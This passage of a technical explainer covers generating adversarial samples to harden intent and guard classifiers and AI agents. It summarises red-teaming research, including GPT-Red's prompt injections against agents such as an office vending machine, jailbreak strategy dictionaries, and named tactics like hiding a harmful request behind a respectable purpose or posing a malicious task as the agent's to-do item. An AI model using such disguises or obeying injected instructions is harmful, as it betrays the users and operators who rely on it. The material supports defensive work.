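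For the German assistant, Le and colleagues then added successful samples to the training data once, which is static augmentation. The original classifier got only about 15% of the adversarial test messages right. The retrained one gained 70 points on them and lost 1 point on ordinary messages. On MASSIVE, the gain was 25 points and the loss was again 1. Both adversarial test sets came from the same generator as the training samples, so these gains don't show that the classifier would handle rewrites from other sources. Le and colleagues also note that T5 sometimes changes the meaning, and that they had not yet determined how closely its output resembles what customers say.

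### Training an attacker by reinforcement learning

The Amazon generator learned from a fixed collection of mistakes. Reinforcement learning lets a generator learn from its own attempts, in a loop:

1. **Sample.** The generator writes one or more candidates for a message.
2. **Score.** The target classifier labels each candidate, and a separate check measures whether the meaning has survived.
3. **Reward.** A formula combines the scores into a single number.
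4. **Update.** A training algorithm adjusts the generator's parameters so that candidates with better-than-expected rewards become more likely and the rest less likely.

The loop needs the classifier's output but not its gradients. Over many messages, the generator shifts towards the kinds of rewriting the classifier handles badly.

Kassem and Saad used this loop in TPRL, short for targeted paraphrasing via reinforcement learning. They started with FLAN-T5-large, which is small by today's standards, and first trained it to paraphrase. From 560,550 sentence pairs they kept 96,073, discarding among others any pair whose sentences shared more than half their words, so that the model would learn to rewrite and not to copy. In the reinforcement-learning stage, the reward for turning message $x$ with label $y$ into $x'$ was

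$$r = 0.5\,\bigl(1 - p(y \mid x')\bigr) + 0.5\,\mathrm{MI}(x, x')$$

The first term grows as the classifier becomes less confident in the correct label. The second, mutual implication, is the average of another language model's estimates of how far each sentence implies the other. Kassem and Saad chose it because a common similarity score rates "I bought an iPad" and "I bought a Laptop" as nearly equivalent.

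Here is how the formula would treat three rewrites of "My replacement card never arrived", using invented figures:

| Candidate | Probability of "card arrival" | Mutual implication | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new card you sent still isn't here | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.575 |
| Still waiting on the plastic you were meant to post | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.800 |
| I lost my replacement card | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.525 |

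The last candidate misleads the classifier most, but it earns the smallest reward because it is a different request. The update would make rewrites like the second more likely. TPRL also subtracts a penalty when the generator moves too far from the original paraphrase model, which discourages incoherent text that scores well.

The reward is 0.5 both for a perfect paraphrase that leaves the classifier fully confident and for an unrelated sentence that fools it completely. Kassem and Saad therefore discarded finished samples with a mutual implication below 0.5. They added the rest to the training data and trained a new classifier from scratch.

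The TPRL study tested five classifiers on sentiment, news topics, hate speech and offensive tweets. None of these is intent classification in the usual sense, although detecting hate speech is close to what a guard classifier does. The classifiers got between 35% and 42% of TPRL's test samples right before the extra training and between 42% and 49% afterwards, an average gain of about 8 points. Some of the remaining errors may be correct answers, because human judges found that only 72% of 36 TPRL samples had kept their label. In one sample, TPRL rewrote a reviewer's remark that a film "proves that a fresh take is always possible" as praise for not reinventing the wheel.

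As a control, Kassem and Saad ran the same paraphrase model without reinforcement learning. The classifiers got 63% to 90% of the model's paraphrases right before training on them, and training changed those scores by less than 2 points. They didn't run the control on every dataset, so the comparison is rough, but reinforcement learning seems to have made the paraphrases much more misleading.

Accuracy on ordinary text mostly rose slightly, with some exceptions, such as RoBERTa-large's drop from 85.9% to 84.5% on offensive tweets. The loop can also fail outright, as it did when the generator never learned to fool BERT-base on the hate-speech data.

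An attacker rewarded only for success may keep repeating the few strategies that work. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also rewards attacks that differ from past attempts. It reports that the attacks became considerably more varied and still worked, but it tested them on chat models rather than classifiers. It also uses a language model to write a wide range of goals for the attacker, each with its own rule for judging success.

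### GPT-Red and self-play

TPRL trains its attacker against a fixed classifier. In self-play, the attacker and its target train together, so the attacker has to find new weaknesses as training removes the old ones. OpenAI's post *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes a large-scale example. GPT-Red is a language model trained to write prompt injections, which are instructions meant to divert an AI system from its task. An attacker might hide one in an email, webpage or file that an AI agent will read.

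GPT-Red trained alongside a varied group of defender models in simulated scenarios. Each scenario specified what GPT-Red could control, such as the body of an email, and what counted as a successful attack. GPT-Red earned a reward when its attack succeeded. Defenders earned one when they resisted the attack and finished their original task, so they could not succeed by refusing everything. OpenAI used as much computation on GPT-Red as on some of its largest runs of post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text.

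In a recreation of an earlier contest, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. The scenarios differed from those in its training. After practising on a simulation, it also got an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On the company's hardest benchmark of direct prompt injections, which the attacker sends to the model itself, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier. Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against it. This figure probably overstates the model's resistance to a new attacker, because the model was trained on GPT-Red's attacks. An attack type called "Fake Chain-of-Thought", which an early version of GPT-Red had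 discovered, worked over 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but under 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no sign that the model had become robust by refusing legitimate requests.

These results all concern chat models and agents, and there are reasons to doubt that they carry over to classifiers. An agent can resist an attack by ignoring a planted instruction and continuing with its task, whereas a classifier can only output a label and is often a much smaller model. It is also harder to judge whether an attack on a classifier succeeded. A simulation can record whether an agent sent a file to the wrong server, whatever the wording of the attack. When an attack changes a classifier's label, someone still has to check that the message kept its original intent. TPRL failed to preserve the intent in more than a quarter of the samples that people checked.

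### People rewarded for fooling the model

In adversarial data collection, people write messages while seeing the model's predictions, and usually earn a bonus for each one the model gets wrong. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019) used this method on a classifier of offensive language, a forerunner of today's guard classifiers. In each of three rounds, workers wrote 1,000 examples meant to fool the current classifier, and the researchers then retrained it on everything collected so far. Other workers wrote 3,000 examples without trying to fool a classifier. The adversarial messages contained fewer words from a list of offensive terms and took more understanding of language to recognise. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) report in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* that over successive rounds, people found it harder to fool the classifiers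 trained on adversarial data than those trained on ordinary data.

The most detailed studies of this method use other language tasks. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, had workers write statements that did or didn't follow from one of ten paragraphs. One group wrote without a model, a second tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers updated after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements per round for 20 rounds. Other workers then labelled the statements without seeing the original labels, and the researchers discarded any without strong agreement.

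For the first four rounds, ordinary data gave the highest accuracy on a separate test written by experts. Accuracy with ordinary data then levelled off, while adversarial data continued to improve it. After 20 rounds, the model trained on the third group's data reached 84.4%, making 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. Human accuracy was 93.2%. The third group's statements used a wider range of words and grew more complex from round to round, which probably explains their advantage in later rounds. This data also helped another model, ALBERT, which reached 85.8% with it and 83.1% with ordinary data.

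Each adversarial statement cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, because it took longer to write and check. The researchers discarded 37% of the third group's statements and 30% of the ordinary ones. The advantage also disappeared on two outside datasets for the same task, where all three kinds of data gave similar accuracy.

Kaushik and colleagues found a less favourable result in question answering. They randomly assigned 741 people to write questions about Wikipedia passages, either trying to fool one of two models or working without a model. Everyone earned 75 cents for five questions, and those trying to fool a model earned another 15 cents for each question that fooled it. The study took seven months and cost about $50,000.

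Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better than models trained on ordinary ones on adversarial tests from earlier research. RoBERTa, for instance, scored 6 to 9 points higher. But on 12 other question-answering datasets, training on ordinary questions usually worked better. For BERT, it was significantly better on nine of them, and by more than 10 points on six. When Kaushik and colleagues mixed the new questions with existing training data, the adversarial questions matched the ordinary ones on more datasets than before, though the ordinary ones still gave better results on several.

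The bonus may explain part of this. People avoided the kinds of questions that the model answered well, so only 50 questions in one adversarial set began with "when", compared with 148 in the matching ordinary set. Training on a random selection of the writers' questions, including failed attempts, usually gave better results on other tests than training only on the questions that fooled the model. A developer who pays for adversarial data should therefore probably train on the failed attempts too. Kaushik and colleagues also suggest giving people existing questions to edit, which would keep the mix of topics closer to normal.

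The results of the two studies are largely compatible. Kaushik and colleagues collected only one round of data, and Wallace and colleagues also found that ordinary data worked better after one round. With more rounds, Wallace and colleagues saw gains from adversarial data, but only on new statements about the same ten paragraphs. A bank assistant with 77 fixed intents resembles that narrow setting, so many rounds of adversarial writing might help there. A guard classifier must handle messages on any subject, so the case for relying on adversarial data alone is weaker.

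### Cost, naturalness, label risk and variety

| Generator | Cost | Naturalness | Risk of a wrong label | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | Very low | Usually fluent, sometimes with odd terms | Low for everyday wording, higher for specialist terms | Low |
| Prompted rewriting | About 50 cents for 9,750 paraphrases in 2023 | Fluent but rather formal | None found for plain paraphrases, higher for disguises | Wide vocabulary, no slang |
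| Amazon's generator | Three trained models and a supply of real traffic | Closest to real requests | Depends on the paraphrase detector | Limited to mistakes found in the traffic |
| TPRL | A training run with constant calls to the classifier | Fluent | 28% in a small human check | May narrow as training continues |
| Human writers | About 33 cents per question for Kaushik and colleagues | Natural, but skewed towards the model's weak points | Moderate, so others must check | Wide, and growing over the rounds |

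Prompted rewriting is the obvious first method for the bank assistant because it costs almost nothing. Human writers can then add the slang, abbreviations and broken grammar that it tends to leave out. An attacker model trained by reinforcement learning is more useful to a guard's developer, because real attackers will also keep whatever gets past the guard and build on it.

Checking adversarial samples now costs more than writing them. ChatGPT produced thousands of paraphrases for 50 cents, but a researcher still had to read all of them to confirm that their labels were correct.

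## Checking that samples keep their labels and differ from one another

An adversarial sample helps in training only if its label is still correct and it differs in some useful way from the samples already collected. Both conditions are hard to check automatically. The label may be wrong even when a rewrite shares almost every word with the original, because the few changed words can express a different intent. Two rewrites with no words in common may also be variations of the same trick.

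### What wrong labels do in training

Generators make the most labelling mistakes when intents are similar. In *Data Augmentation for Intent Classification with Off-the-shelf Large Language Models*, Sahu, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 the name of an intent and ten example messages, and had it write more. They checked the results with a reference classifier, a BERT model trained on all the human-labelled data. In the Banking77 dataset, GPT-3 did worst on "topping up by card". The classifier accepted only 33% of the messages written for that intent and assigned many of the others to "top-up failed". In one of the messages it reassigned, the customer said that their last attempt to top up hadn't worked.

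Sahu and colleagues then trained new classifiers on the generated messages, using either each message's intended label or the label assigned by the reference classifier. The table shows the new classifiers' accuracy on ordinary test messages.

| Training data | CLINC150 | Banking77 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten real messages per intent | 90.3% | 83.4% |
| Plus messages from the smallest GPT-3 model | 91.3% | 79.3% |
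| The same, relabelled | 95.1% | 88.5% |
| Plus messages from the largest GPT-3 model | 94.1% | 83.6% |
| The same, relabelled | 95.1% | 88.9% |

On Banking77, the smallest model's messages lowered accuracy by 4 points with their intended labels and raised it by 5 points with corrected labels. Part of that gain comes from the reference classifier, which was trained on thousands of real messages that were not in the new classifiers' training data.

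Checking only accuracy can also miss the harm that generated messages do. On CLINC150, adding the largest model's messages to the real training messages raised accuracy on the 150 intents, but the classifier then recognised only 27% of the messages that fit none of them, down from 50%. Relabelling brought this back up to 41%.

Wrong labels become more common when developers keep only the rewrites that fool a classifier, which Sahu and colleagues weren't trying to do. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 rewrites and changes the intent in 50 of them. The classifier correctly labels 45 of those 50 with the new intent, and it makes real mistakes on 95 of the other 950. All 140 appear to fool the classifier, so the developer keeps them, but 45 of them (32%) have the wrong label. If training later reduces the real mistakes from 95 to 19, the share of wrong labels rises to 70%. These figures are invented,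 but in general, as a classifier improves, wrong labels account for a larger share of its apparent errors.

Checking labels matters most for a guard classifier, where a wrong label can teach the model to raise false alarms. *DARWIN* (2026) describes a training loop that disguises both harmful and harmless prompts and records the first disguise that the guard misclassifies. The disguises are meant to preserve the original intent. If one accidentally removes the harmful request, the guard would correctly classify the result as harmless, but the loop would train it to flag such messages unless a separate check removed the sample.

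*Elephant in the Room* (2020) found that early attacks on sentiment classifiers tended to succeed by reversing the opinion in a review, and warned that the resulting samples might be useless for adversarial training.

### Similarity thresholds

The filter that needs the least compute embeds the original and the edited message and computes their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. It rejects any edit that scores below a threshold. TextFooler had such a filter, but its threshold was far too low.

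Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, tested samples from TextFooler and from GeneticAttack, an earlier attack that also swaps synonyms. Ten crowd workers rated each sample from 1 to 5 on whether the changes preserved the original meaning. Morris and colleagues required an average of 4 ("agree"), but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. In one sample about a film, TextFooler had changed "riveting" to "baffling" and "romantic ride" to "sappy motorbike".

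The wording of the question affects such ratings. Morris and colleagues warn that people asked whether two texts are "similar" tend to say yes when the texts share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed. This may be why earlier human checks gave better results.

Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to choose stricter thresholds. Without changing the search, they raised the minimum similarity between swapped words from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of at least 0.98 between whole texts, and added a grammar checker.

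| Reviews | Meaning rating, original filters | Meaning rating, strict filters | Attack success, original filters | Attack success, strict filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB films | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp businesses | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single-sentence film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

TextFooler's success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset, so much of its apparent success had depended on edits that people wouldn't accept. The strict figures probably understate the danger, because a threshold this high also rejects some good samples. Most of the drop came from the rule about swapped words. Without it, the success rate on the single-sentence reviews was 52.9%, compared with 28.7% without the rule about whole texts and 11.6% without the grammar checker.

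Morris and colleagues found that training on cleaner samples helped BERT only slightly. From 9,595 single-sentence reviews, the original attack made 7,382 samples and the strict one made 825. Adding the original attack's samples to BERT's training data slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, while adding the strict ones slightly raised it. On average over five training runs, neither set made BERT significantly more robust. Both experiments used static augmentation, so they don't rule out a benefit from attacking the model repeatedly as it learns.

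Even a strict similarity threshold can miss small edits that change the label. "My card never arrived" and "My card has arrived" differ by one word, but only the first is a complaint. A threshold high enough to separate them may reject every paraphrase that substantially changes the wording.

A developer can instead compare the new message with examples of every intent. Castillo-López, Lombard and colleagues (2026), in *How DDAIR you?*, average the embeddings of the $n$ example messages $u_i^{(y)}$ for each intent $y$ to get a centre for that intent:

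$$c_y = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\!\left(u_i^{(y)}\right)$$

Here $f$ is the embedding model. If a generated message lies closer to another intent's centre than to its own, the filter treats it as ambiguous. The developer can then drop the message, or tell the language model which intent the message resembles too closely and ask for a rewrite.

Castillo-López and colleagues found that dropping ambiguous messages lowered their classifiers' macro-F1 on Banking77. This score combines missed messages and false matches and gives each intent equal weight. With two real examples per intent and ten messages from Mistral 7B, it fell from 56.6 to between 48 and 51, depending on the embedding model, probably because dropping messages left some intents with very few. Rewriting the ambiguous messages instead raised the score by less than a point.

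The filter did help with a hospital receptionist robot that has only eight broad intents, such as "inform" and "request". More than 40% of Mistral's messages for this robot were ambiguous when measured with two of the three embedding models, and dropping them raised the score from 62.2 to as much as 75.2.

For adversarial training, a developer wants messages that keep their intent but sound as if they have a different one, and this filter is likely to reject them.

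### Entailment, judge models and spot checks

Two-way entailment checks whether two messages imply each other, rather than whether they are similar. "I lost my card and need a new one" implies "I need a new card", but the reverse isn't true, because the card could have expired. A two-way check would therefore reject that rewrite, which a one-way check would accept. Two-way entailment should also catch a reversed meaning better than a similarity score does.

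Checking for two-way entailment, where the original and the rewrite must each imply the other, still depends on a language model's judgement. Kassem and Saad's filter of this kind let through many samples that no longer matched their labels. The check can also be stricter than an intent classifier needs. For example, it would reject the Amazon generator's rewrite that changed a book rating but kept the intent.

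A language model can check whether a rewritten message keeps its original intent. The developer gives the model the message and definitions of the possible intents, and keeps the message only if the model picks the original one. Sahu and colleagues tried this with GPT-3 on three easily confused Banking77 intents, and the share of correctly labelled messages rose from 57% to 66%. GPT-3 could tell these intents apart only 79% of the time, compared with 95% for a BERT classifier trained on all the data. Current models are much better at this, but any model will miss mistakes on intents it confuses.

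Developers should not use the classifier under attack to decide the samples' labels. *Data Augmentation with Paraphrase Generation and Entity Extraction for Multimodal Dialogue System* (2022) mostly assumes that a paraphrase keeps the original's intent, but in one variant it uses the existing classifier's label when that classifier is at least 90% confident. This may be reasonable for ordinary paraphrases, but for adversarial samples it would replace correct labels with the mistakes that training should fix.

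For an intent classifier, it also makes more sense to ask the judge whether two messages have the same intent than whether they have the same overall meaning. *perturber* (2026) used Llama-3.3-70B, a different and stronger model than the one writing the rewrites, to judge whether the messages in each of 313 pairs had the same meaning. It also measured how many characters had changed, because the judge's approval is weak evidence when the messages are nearly identical. The judge often marked the meaning as changed when the edit only added context at the beginning, which often leaves the sender's intent unchanged.

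Judge models still find many faults in samples from word-swapping attacks. In *LBA* (2026), GPT-4o assessed samples from five attacks that need only the classifier's final label. The attacks' scores for preserving the original meaning ranged from 61% to 66% on film reviews and from 73% to 87% on news articles.

People remain the final check, although they don't always agree. In the study by Morris and colleagues, an average of only about five of the ten workers chose the most common rating for a sample. Hiding the expected label while people pick an intent probably helps, since they may otherwise just accept it.

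A spot check estimates a batch's error rate but removes only the mistakes it finds. Showing that the error rate is low also takes a lot of reading. If 3% of a large batch has wrong labels, a random sample of 100 will contain no mistakes about 5% of the time. A clean sample of 100 is therefore decent evidence that the error rate is below 3%, but a batch of 10,000 could still contain nearly 300 wrong labels. The sample should come from the messages that fooled the classifier, because wrong labels are more common among them.

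### Why different wording isn't enough

Stricter label checks tend to reduce variety. Sahu and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they adjusted GPT-3's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. Higher temperatures gave more varied messages, but fewer of them fitted the intended label. At low temperatures, the messages stayed close to the examples GPT-3 was given and were less useful for training, even though more of them fitted their labels.

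The simplest measure of variety is word overlap. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), a study of tools for attacking generative AI, still uses the share of words that prompts have in common as its main measure of diversity. Another common measure is the average distance between the samples' embeddings. Both take little compute, but neither directly measures strategy coverage, the number of distinct ways of deceiving the model.

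Two attempts to get a harmful request past a guard may share few words and have quite different embeddings, yet use the same tactic. For example, one might present the request as part of a chemistry lesson and the other as research for a museum exhibit, but both disguise it with a respectable purpose. A guard trained on a thousand such cover stories may be no better prepared for a request split across several messages.

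The problem is worst with attackers trained by reinforcement learning, whose output can narrow to the few types of attack that earn rewards. Researchers call this mode collapse. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured it in three training runs against a chat model. The attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests, and Tava calculated the average distance $d_b$ between the embeddings of the attacks for request $b$. The ratio

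$$\text{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

compares the attacker after $u$ updates with the untrained one. After 24 updates, the ratio was between 0.61 and 0.63 in all three runs, so the attacks had lost more than a third of their spread. Over the same period, the success rate against the original chat model rose by between 58 and 81 points. A developer who looked only at the success rate would have seen nothing wrong.

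In two runs the attacks became more varied before they narrowed, with the ratio reaching 1.41 and 1.66, so an early check could have been misleading. Tava's ratio also depends on embeddings, and it can't be used to count the strategies the attacker had stopped using.

Directly rewarding distance between samples sometimes helps. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), such a reward improved success on types of attack goal outside the training data, but it also made some training runs collapse. An attacker can also increase the distance without finding new attacks. Attackers trained with RL-Hammer, a method for training attackers against AI agents, earned diversity rewards partly by changing capital letters and adding irrelevant text in front of the same attack.

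*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* reports diversity of style separately from overall diversity and acknowledges that both are hard to measure.

### A dictionary of attack strategies

Dictionary learning offers a more direct way to measure strategy coverage. It compares descriptions of how the attacks work instead of the attacks themselves. The method has four steps:

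1. A language model reads each successful attack and describes its strategies in general terms, leaving out the topic, names and other details.
2. An embedding model turns each description into a list of $p$ numbers. The $N$ lists become the columns of a matrix $X$.
3. An algorithm looks for $K$ basic strategies, far fewer than $N$, that can be combined to reproduce all the descriptions. These are the columns of the dictionary $D$.
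4. A language model names each basic strategy after reading the descriptions that best match it.

The third step solves

$$\min_{D,\,\Gamma}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert X - D\Gamma \rVert_F^2 + \alpha \lVert \Gamma \rVert_{1} \quad \text{with each column of } D \text{ no longer than } 1$$

The matrix $\Gamma$ records how much of each basic strategy goes into each description. The first term is half the squared error, summed over every entry of $X$, and it is small when $D\Gamma$ reproduces the descriptions well. The second is the L1 penalty, which is a constant $\alpha$ times the sum of the absolute values in $\Gamma$. Without the limit on column length, the algorithm could avoid the penalty by making $D$ larger and $\Gamma$ smaller.

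The penalty favours explanations that use few strategies. Suppose a description has the embedding (0.6, 0.8) and the dictionary contains the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two columns reproduce the embedding exactly with weights 0.6 and 0.8, for a penalty of 1.4$\alpha$. The third reproduces it alone with weight 1, for a penalty of $\alpha$, so the algorithm selects the third.

To test whether the dictionary covers a new attack, the algorithm describes and embeds the attack in the same way, then finds the few columns of the fixed dictionary $D$ that best reproduce the embedding. Because embeddings can match loosely related ideas, a language model then grades how completely the matching strategies explain the attack. A high grade means the attack mostly reuses known strategies, whatever its wording.

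Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, used this method to test whether new jailbreaks, attacks that get a chat model to answer harmful requests, are mostly recombinations of old ones. They collected 16,901 descriptions of what they call skills from attacks in 32 papers published between November 2022 and November 2024, and compressed them into a dictionary of about 397 basic skills. To make the test fair, they built the dictionary from attacks published before 15 August 2024 and used it to explain later ones.

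On average, five to seven basic skills were enough to explain a skill from a later attack. As the dictionary was built from more of the earlier attacks, its average grade rose and then levelled off at about 4.3 to 4.4 out of 5. Dabas and colleagues take this as evidence that truly new skills are becoming rare. But a language model wrote the descriptions, and it may describe an unfamiliar trick in familiar terms. The attacks in the published papers may also resemble one another more than attacks outside research do.

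Dabas and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B on harmful requests disguised with combinations of skills. Both are chat models, which learn to refuse requests rather than label them. After training, they gave fewer harmful answers to attacks that weren't in the training data, including attacks spread over several turns, and still rarely refused requests needlessly. Covering more skills improved robustness in ways that adding data alone did not, and training on deeper combinations helped against more complex attacks.

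Counting strategies can miss some of the differences between samples, though. *MT-JailBench* (2026) found that an attack with one fixed plan could explore many different routes against chat models through random variation alone.

### More successful attacks, weaker defence

A more successful attacker can produce worse training data. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed this with AI agents that use tools such as email and banking software. The attacks were prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the data the agents read. Attack success was the share of attacked tasks in which the agent followed the hidden instruction.

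He and colleagues first used two existing methods, RL-Hammer and PISmith, to train attackers on 560 combinations of a user's task and a malicious one. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith produced 7,132 successful attacks and RL-Hammer produced 4,282. They then trained a fresh copy of the agent on each collection and tested both copies with three kinds of attack not used in training. Two of these were adaptive and could make about 250 attempts per task. In the worst case, the agent trained on PISmith's larger collection failed on 47.5% of the tasks, while the agent trained on RL-Hammer's failed on 27.5%.

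They repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B and with a second way of training the agents. Reinforcement learning rewarded an agent for finishing the user's task without obeying the attacker. In supervised training, the agent learned to copy the actions of an agent that hadn't seen the attack. The last column is for PIPETTE-Red, the new attacker that He and colleagues built.

| Agent and training method | Worst-case attack success, RL-Hammer data | PISmith data | PIPETTE-Red data |
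|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four settings. But the test had only 40 tasks, so each counts for 2.5 points. The gap is eight tasks in the first row and only one or two in the others. The evidence that more attacks can weaken a defence therefore comes mostly from one comparison. It is safer to conclude that thousands of extra attacks brought no clear benefit.

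The dictionary method suggests why. He et al. built a dictionary from each attacker's successful attacks, updated it every 25 training steps, and graded it from 0 to 1 on how well it explained one of the three test attacks. RL-Hammer's grade levelled off at about 0.20 for Qwen3-4B and 0.35 for Llama. PISmith's grade stopped rising or fell after the first two updates. Both attackers kept adding successful attacks without covering many more of the strategies in that test.

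### Rewarding new strategies

PIPETTE-Red makes coverage part of the attacker's reward. If $s$ is 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one, and $\mathrm{ES}(D, a)$ is the grade for how well the current dictionary explains attack $a$, the coverage reward is

$$r_{\text{cov}} = s\,\bigl(1 - \mathrm{ES}(D, a)\bigr)$$

A successful attack with a grade of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.1, and one with a grade of 0.2 gets 0.8. A failed attack gets 0, however original it is, which stops the attacker from writing nonsense to look new. The attacker also gets the usual reward for success, with twice the weight, and a small reward for keeping to the required format.

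Every 25 steps, PIPETTE-Red rebuilds its dictionary of 32 basic strategies. One strategy is to pretend that the user's task is already finished and then give new instructions. Another is to present the malicious task as an item on the agent's own to-do list. The rebuild keeps the earlier descriptions and adds only those from attacks that the old dictionary explained poorly, with a grade below 0.5. Otherwise, the attacker could find one new strategy and repeat it for full reward, or return to old strategies once the dictionary had dropped them.

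The resulting collection explained the test attack much better, with grades of about 0.60 for Qwen3-4B and 0.77 for Llama. It also gave the strongest defence in all four settings. However, PIPETTE-Red found more successful attacks than either rival, 8,299 against Qwen3-4B and 2,112 against Llama, so its advantage could partly come from having more attacks. The three attackers also sampled their attacks differently. He and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that low coverage is the only cause of the weaker defences, and that nobody has compared the grades with human judgements.

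Some of the defended agents also became much worse at completing tasks. Without any attack, the original Llama agent completed 40.2% of its tasks. Supervised training reduced this to about 16% with data from RL-Hammer or PISmith and to 29.9% with data from PIPETTE-Red. An agent that completes few tasks may resist an attack simply because it does less.

He and colleagues therefore also changed the agent's training. Their agent first checks whether the data it has just read contains instructions, and then whether each planned action serves the user's request. During training, it also gets feedback on each token, based on comparing how likely it would be to write that token if told to ignore the attack and if told to obey it. With the same PIPETTE-Red data, these changes raised Llama's task completion to 41.2%, slightly above the original agent's.

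The next table compares the full method, two earlier defences (Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD), and no added defence. The two adaptive attacks, TAP and genetic search, both use a language model to revise failed attempts.

| Agent | Defence | Attack success, TAP | Attack success, genetic search | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% | 40.2% |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% | 29.9% |
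| | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0% | 70.0% | 93.8% |
| | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% | 84.5% |
| | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | None | 50.0% | 92.5% | 50.5% |
| | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% | 49.5% |

These are large improvements, and performance on ordinary tasks barely fell. During attacks, however, the share of user tasks that Qwen3.6-27B completed fell from 97.5% to between 87.5% and 90%. The attack success rates don't estimate how often an agent would fail in general, because He and colleagues chose the 40 tasks from those on which simpler attacks had already succeeded against the undefended Qwen3-4B. A more capable attacker might also succeed more often than the 4-billion-parameter model they used.

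There is much less evidence for classifiers. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) also favours variety over volume, but the study was exploratory and relied partly on a 50-message test. The developer of a guard classifier could still use the dictionary method to find repeated strategies, because the method needs only a collection of successful attacks.

Using the coverage reward to train an attacker against a classifier would take more care. A rewrite that changes the sender's intent could count as a success, and the dictionary may well treat it as a new strategy. The attacker could then earn a high reward for samples with wrong labels. One solution is to multiply the reward by a label check $v$, which is 1 if a judge model finds the original intent intact and 0 otherwise:

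$$r_{\text{cov}} = s\,v\,\bigl(1 - \mathrm{ES}(D, a)\bigr)$$

The same check should apply to the attacker's basic reward for success, which would otherwise still pay for changing the intent.

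## Training the classifier on adversarial samples

After static augmentation, a classifier will probably get most of the added samples right, but an attacker can then look for new ones that fool it.

In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) collected 1,000 film reviews that TextFooler had edited to fool an ordinary BERT classifier. A second BERT, which they had trained adversarially, classified 94% of these reviews correctly. But when they ran TextFooler against the second BERT, 66% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 85% against the ordinary one. Samples made against an old model poorly predict what will fool the current one, so adversarial training generates new samples as the model changes.

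### The training loop

The loop starts with a classifier trained on clean data $D$, an attack, and an empty pool $P$. Each round has four steps:

1. Take some messages from $D$ and run the attack on them against the current classifier, $\theta_t$.
2. Check that the results keep their labels, and add those that do to $P$ with the correct labels.
3. Draw a training set, with a share $s$ from $P$ and the rest from $D$.
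4. Train on this set to get $\theta_{t+1}$, then return to step 1.

The developer stops after a fixed number of rounds, or when the success rate of attacks on a separate set of messages stops falling. Static augmentation is the same procedure with only one round.

The pool keeps old attacks in the training data. Without it, the classifier might learn to resist this round's attacks while losing its resistance to the last round's. The clean data likewise preserves accuracy on ordinary messages. Howe and colleagues used a loop of this form in their scaling study. Some other versions keep no old samples, and some store attack strategies instead of finished messages.

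### Making the attack cheap enough to repeat

Step 1 usually takes the most computation. TextFooler runs the classifier once per word just to rank the words, and it uses a separate similarity model that can take up 9 GB of graphics memory. A developer can do this once, but repeating it throughout training is much harder.

Yoo and Qi designed a cheaper attack called A2T, short for "Attacking to Training". It scores the importance of the $i$-th word with a gradient:

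$$I(x_i) = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} L(\theta, x, y) \rVert_1$$

Here $e_i$ is the word's embedding. The score is high when a small change to the embedding would change the loss a lot. Scoring every word takes one forward and one backward pass. A2T also uses a similarity model that needs a tenth of the memory. Attacking 1,000 film reviews took TextFooler 17,268 seconds and A2T 5,988. Switching only TextFooler's ranking to the gradient method cut its time to 8,760 seconds, so the ranking accounts for most of the saving.

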